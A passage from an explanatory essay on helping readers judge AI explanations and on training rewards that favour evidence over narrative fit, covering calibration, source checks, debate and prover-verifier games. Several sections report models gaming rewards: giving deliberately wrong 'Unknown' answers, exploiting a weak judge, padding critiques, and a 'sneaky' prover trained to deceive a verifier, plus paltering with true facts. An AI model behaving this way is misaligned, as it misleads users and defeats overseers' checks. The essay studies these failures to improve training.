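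Showing a model's own probabilities has had mixed results. In a puzzle experiment with 100 people, Cohen and colleagues found that participants who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of wrong answers, while those who saw explanations corrected 16.2%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance, and the answers came from different models. On the law-school logic questions, explanations did better than probabilities.

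### What a reader can do alone

Checking individual facts is the best-supported method. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. In 11 cases, people gave the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked about the separate facts, and reached the right answer. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

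Readers can also ask the AI for the case against its answer. The same 16 people tried their questions again with suggested follow-ups, including "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and in the other three they replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. This is weak support for using follow-ups, but most of their answers were already right, so there was little to correct. They also chose their own follow-ups, so the result doesn't show how well any particular follow-up works.

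The resident could try explaining a plausible alternative before asking the chatbot for one, since there is better evidence for doing this oneself, as Hirt and Markman's baseball fans did. Asking in a new conversation may help keep the dumping story from influencing the chatbot's answer. The resident should then compare the facts behind each account and ignore how well it reads.

Readers can also ask what they would expect to see if the claim were false. Explanations usually describe what would happen if it were true, which covers only half of the likelihood ratio. If the plant isn't dumping, the resident might expect to find dead fish upstream, invoices from a new waste contractor, or clean water just below the outflow. A list of such signs from the chatbot wouldn't be evidence, but the resident could use it to decide what to look for. Probability theory and forensic practice support this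 check, but none of these experiments tested it on readers of AI explanations.

Finally, readers can put the explanation away and write out the mechanism step by step. As with zippers, this may show people that they understand less than they thought, but it won't necessarily change what they believe. It is therefore safer to use the exercise to find unsupported steps than to test the whole claim. In the chatbot's story, waste has to bypass the treatment system, reach the river and kill the fish, and the inspector has to find out and accept money to keep quiet. The resident can ask "How do you know?" about each step, but so far has evidence only that the fish died.

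## How could training reward evidence over narrative fit?

Preference training rewards explanations that people like, and people often like an explanation that accounts for everything. Developers could instead reward qualities that an explanation can't have just by fitting the facts. The table lists five possibilities and how far researchers have taken each.

| What earns the reward | Status |
|---|---|
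| Readers end up with more accurate beliefs | Trained and tested on people |
| The model states its confidence, and the confidence is calibrated | Trained |
| A source supports each claim | Trained |
| The case for a true claim is stronger than the case for its denial | An idea in this form, but researchers have trained models with related methods |
| Readers still believe the claim without the linking sentences | An idea only |

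### Making readers more accurate

Suppose that 20% of a set of claims are true, and that readers start with a credence of 0.2 in each. A model writes a story for every claim, and each story raises readers' credence to 0.5. One way to grade the stories is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a reader gave to whatever turned out to be the case. For a true claim, the score rises from ln 0.2 to ln 0.5, a gain of 0.92. For a false one, the reader's probability that it is false drops from 0.8 to 0.5, a loss of 0.47. The average change is

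0.2 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ −0.19

Training on this score would therefore discourage the stories, whereas training on approval could easily encourage them.

The selective model from earlier, which can explain 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, would do better. If readers update by Bayes's theorem, their credence rises to 0.43 when the model can explain a claim and falls to 0.03 when it can't, which improves their average score by 0.13.

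The result depends on which claims the researchers choose. If half the claims had been true and readers had still started at 0.2, the same indiscriminate stories would have gained 0.22 on average. Those readers would have been too sceptical, so anything that made them believe more would have helped. A training set of mostly surprising truths could therefore teach a model to argue for every claim.

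Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, with a reward of this kind:

1. The model writes a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question, such as the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples.
2. A reader sees the paragraph and the question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
3. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

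Small models served as readers during training, and people served as readers in the final test. The table compares the resulting model with one that Band and colleagues rewarded for including the right answer, and with an earlier stage of their own model, trained only to imitate paragraphs that express doubt.

| Training | Human readers' accuracy | Their calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the right answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
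| Imitated paragraphs that express doubt | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers were right about equally often with all three, but they were far less overconfident when the model had learned from readers' forecasts. Simulated readers were also better calibrated on biomedical questions, which the model had not been trained on, although their error was still 0.342.

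These paragraphs didn't necessarily contain more evidence, though. The paragraph about the apple barrel gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%. Readers could do well by copying such numbers, especially because the researchers had told them to ignore what they already knew. In the river case, a chatbot could earn a good reward by telling the resident the chance of dumping is 20%. That answer would be better than the bribery story, but it would give the resident nothing to check.

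*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler reward based on whether a listener accepts an answer. Accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers tie for first, followed by rejected right answers, then accepted wrong answers. The listener in training was another model, and the researchers hid the answer itself so that the listener had to judge by how the response sounded.

In a small test, five people accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, down from 32 before training, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right, but the detail mainly signaled confidence. One correct answer gave only "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for the month of the attack.

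Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to training the explanation itself. People had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a social media post. The model gave them hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a simulator to predict them. They then rewarded the model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right decision.

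In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions. They were right 50.2% of the time without hints and 63.8% with hints from the trained model. With other kinds of hints, including those from a model trained on 18,891 human preferences and from one trained to reach correct verdicts itself, they were right between 51.2% and 55.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the explanations people prefer aren't the ones that help them most. In a second task, guessing a politician's party from a speech, the method raised accuracy from 50.7% without hints to 61.7%.

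The trained model's hints may still have conveyed its verdict. When an AI had written the post, 81.4% of the model's hints pointed towards features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. A reader could use such hints to guess the verdict without weighing the features. The experiment didn't include a group that saw only a verdict, which would have helped to show how much the hints added.

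Hiding the final answer from the model that evaluates the reasoning is a partial remedy. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a model predicts which of two images people prefer. Part of its reward depends on whether its reasoning, with the final answer removed, leads a separate model to the right choice. This improved the first model's accuracy, but removing the final answer doesn't always hide it, because the reasoning can reveal it much earlier.

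### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its own confidence and reward it for being calibrated. Ordinary training on questions with known answers pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, which encourages overconfident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and its average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

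They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On other question sets, it cut the error from 0.46 to 0.21.

Small changes to this formula can make it favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is c plus the logarithmic score of the model's confidence in its own answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.07 if it gave its best answer and stated 60% confidence. It could get about 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence close to 0. With this reward, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average score whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

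*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models do learn this trick. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions like those Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
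| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the failing models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Band and colleagues' reward is also logarithmic, but it doesn't have this flaw because it scores the probability given to the true answer instead of the answer the model chose.

Even a well-designed reward can create a conflict between accuracy and calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method called DCPO that, to reduce this conflict, trains the model's reasoning separately from its stated confidence.

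A single confidence score for a whole explanation doesn't show which parts are doubtful. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to put a confidence score on each sentence of a long answer and rewards scores that match how factual the sentences are. In the river story, the chatbot could give the resignation a high score and the bribe a low one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites the finished answer with hedging phrases that match a calibrated level of confidence.

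Scores for separate sentences can still mislead readers about the whole. If a story makes five independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance that they are all true is only about 0.33. A reader who sees five fairly high scores in a connected story may not multiply them. Damani et al. and Tan et al. measured the models' confidence, not readers' beliefs, so their results don't show whether a low score would stop a good story from persuading people.

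### Rewarding claims that a source supports

A third kind of reward requires the model to show where its claims come from. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that had to back its answers with passages quoted word for word from web pages. People judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the researchers trained the model on those judgments.

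People rated GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions, but only 67% of the time on questions that asked for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues warned that a claim can have a supporting source and still be false.

Later methods automate the checking. Band and colleagues tested their model's biographies with FActScore, in which one model splits a text into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. Their model got 46.8% of its claims right, compared with 39.9% for the model they had rewarded for right answers. They think it scored higher partly because its claims were less precise. Using such a check as the reward could therefore make explanations vaguer instead of better supported.

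A source check would catch the bribe, because no document mentions one. It would not catch paltering, which misleads people with true statements. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that a source supports:

R = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

In the earlier example, three of seven known facts favoured dumping and four counted against it. An explanation scores 3/3 if it gives only the three facts that favour dumping and 7/7 if it gives all seven. Both get the full reward, although a trusting resident's credence in dumping would be 0.67 after the first and 0.11 after the second.

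The check fails because it examines sentences one at a time, so it can't catch omitted facts or a false conclusion that the text never states. It also rewards all supported claims equally, so a record of the plant's sale counts as much as a laboratory's solvent reading.

Two additions might help, but both are only ideas here. A grader could ask readers what they concluded from the explanation, then check that conclusion as if the model had written it. The grader could also search for relevant facts independently and lower the reward when the explanation omits strong ones. This would be hard to do well, because someone has to decide which of the many facts about a plant are relevant.

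### Comparing the case for a claim with the case for its denial

Leaving out the other side would be harder if the model had to argue for it too. For each training claim, a model could explain why it is true and, in a separate text, why it is false. Suppose readers start at even odds, and let m_T be the factor by which the case for the true side multiplies the odds on that side. Let m_F be the same factor for the case for the false side. The reward could be

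R = ln(m_T / m_F)

A model that multiplies the odds by 4 whichever side it argues scores ln(4 / 4), or 0. A model that multiplies the odds by 4 when arguing for true claims but only 1.5 for false ones scores ln(4 / 1.5), or 0.98. Persuasiveness therefore raises the score only if it depends on the truth. This formula is only an idea, and a model could exploit it by deliberately writing a weak case for whichever side it thinks is false, which would leave readers relying on the model's opinion again.

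Training methods that set two players against each other close this loophole by rewarding a player on each side for winning. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters. It used 100 pairs of statements on unfamiliar subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

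Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The people who read debates started lower and had more room to improve, which may exaggerate the difference. Accuracy on related questions also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues say this shows that the benefit carried over, but the change was far from statistically significant.

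Results were mixed when the judges were models. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain such differences. Debate beat one-sided argument for three of five pairs of models. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

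In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate. The model solved mathematics problems in one role and criticised solutions in the other, while a weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

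Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver kept its accuracy through much more training. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), while a solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%. Sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

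Critics can exploit the judge too. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer and won nearly every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also made subtle mistakes harder to explain. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way and found that solutions became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

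Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to debate the answers to reading questions, a setup closer to paired explanations. The models had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the training made judges more accurate.

Prover-verifier training trains one model to mislead another. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a small verifier model to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

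The method therefore produces clearer explanations of right answers, but also a model skilled at deception that developers would have to keep away from users. It suits mathematics especially well because a wrong solution must contain a faulty step, whereas a misleading account of the river may contain only true sentences.

### Deleting the links

The most direct test of narrative fit would be to take it away. Software could find the sentences in an explanation that only connect other sentences, such as "This would explain why the inspector left so suddenly", and delete them. Some readers would see the full text and others the shortened one. The effect of the links is

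D = log odds with the links − log odds without them

Suppose a text about the sale, the dead fish and the resignation raises credence from 0.2 to 0.5, but the same text without its links leaves credence at 0.2. Then D is ln 4, or 1.39, and the links caused the whole increase. Suppose another text reports the solvent reading, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. Without links, this text should raise credence from 0.2 to 0.83. If adding the links raises it to 0.86, D is about 0.21. A developer could subtract some multiple of D from the reward, so that a model gains little from belief that depends on the links.

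However, some links convey real inference. The chatbot pointed out that the waste no longer leaving by lorry must be going somewhere, which rightly raised the resident's credence from 0.2 to 0.5. Without that sentence, credence would have stayed at 0.2, so D is again 1.39. Training against high D would penalize the most useful sentence in the explanation, and in mathematics it would penalize nearly every step of a proof.

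A better version would compare the links' effect on true and false claims. If D averages 1.39 for both, the links persuade people without informing them. If it averages 1.39 for true claims and 0.2 for false ones, the links probably help people use evidence, and the reward should go up. Alternatively, a grader could check whether each link's conclusion follows from the stated facts.

The measurement would need care. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against judging models by deleting parts of a text, and some of their reasons apply when a model is used in place of a human reader. The model's answer can change between runs even if the text stays the same, and an unnatural text can cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal. Replacing the links with neutral sentences of the same length and repeating each test several times would reduce these problems. Human readers may also supply the missing links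 themselves, as jurors do.

Training could also make the test useless. A model penalised for sentences that link facts might learn to imply the link in a factual sentence instead, for example by writing that the inspector "abruptly" resigned "just after" the sale.

### What these rewards can't easily supply

Most of these rewards need training claims whose truth is already known. Debate doesn't need them during training, and Kenton and colleagues used the right answers only to measure whether it had worked. For the other rewards, forecasting provides a steady supply of such claims. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes models trained on tens of thousands of questions drawn from the news and rewarded once the outcomes are known. What a model learns from questions that get settled, such as whether the regulator will fine the plant by June, might not carry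 over to claims that may never be settled, such as that the owners bribed the inspector.

Explanations of a model's own behaviour are an exception, because researchers can run the model and see what it does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring such an explanation by how well someone could use it to predict the model's behaviour. For example, it is easy to test an explanation that the model refuses a request only when the word "bomb" appears. But the method can't show whether an explanation of something outside the model, such as the river, is true.

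Model readers cost less than human ones, but they don't respond as people do. When Shu and colleagues gave their original hints to a model, it classified 76.4% of posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people. The researchers suspect the model could already recognise AI writing. In the final experiment, training on the model's simulated decisions gave 55.2% accuracy, more than 8 points below the result from training on human decisions. Band and colleagues replaced people with models more successfully, perhaps because their readers mostly had to find a stated probability.

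Graders may also misjudge how strong a piece of evidence is. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence with each question and recorded their confidence in their answers. On school mathematics problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. GPT-4o's confidence fell, as it should have, but only from 0.92 to 0.88. Both models were somewhat sensitive to the strength of evidence, since they became more confident when it came from a better source or a controlled experiment. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test a grader this way before relying on it.

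Finally, an explanation can be useful without changing what anyone believes. Someone who is already 99% sure that the plant is dumping waste may want to know how, so they can stop it. Under the logarithmic score, even a perfect explanation could earn only about 0.01 for raising that credence to 1. This reward alone would give a model almost nothing for explaining well-known facts, which is much of what people ask chatbots to do. For accepted claims, developers could instead reward explanations that help readers answer new questions about the mechanism.

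Unsupported explanations can also be useful, as long as readers know they are unsupported. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the resident that dumping and a heat wave would each explain the dead fish, that it has no evidence for either, and that a water sample from just below the outflow would help decide between them.
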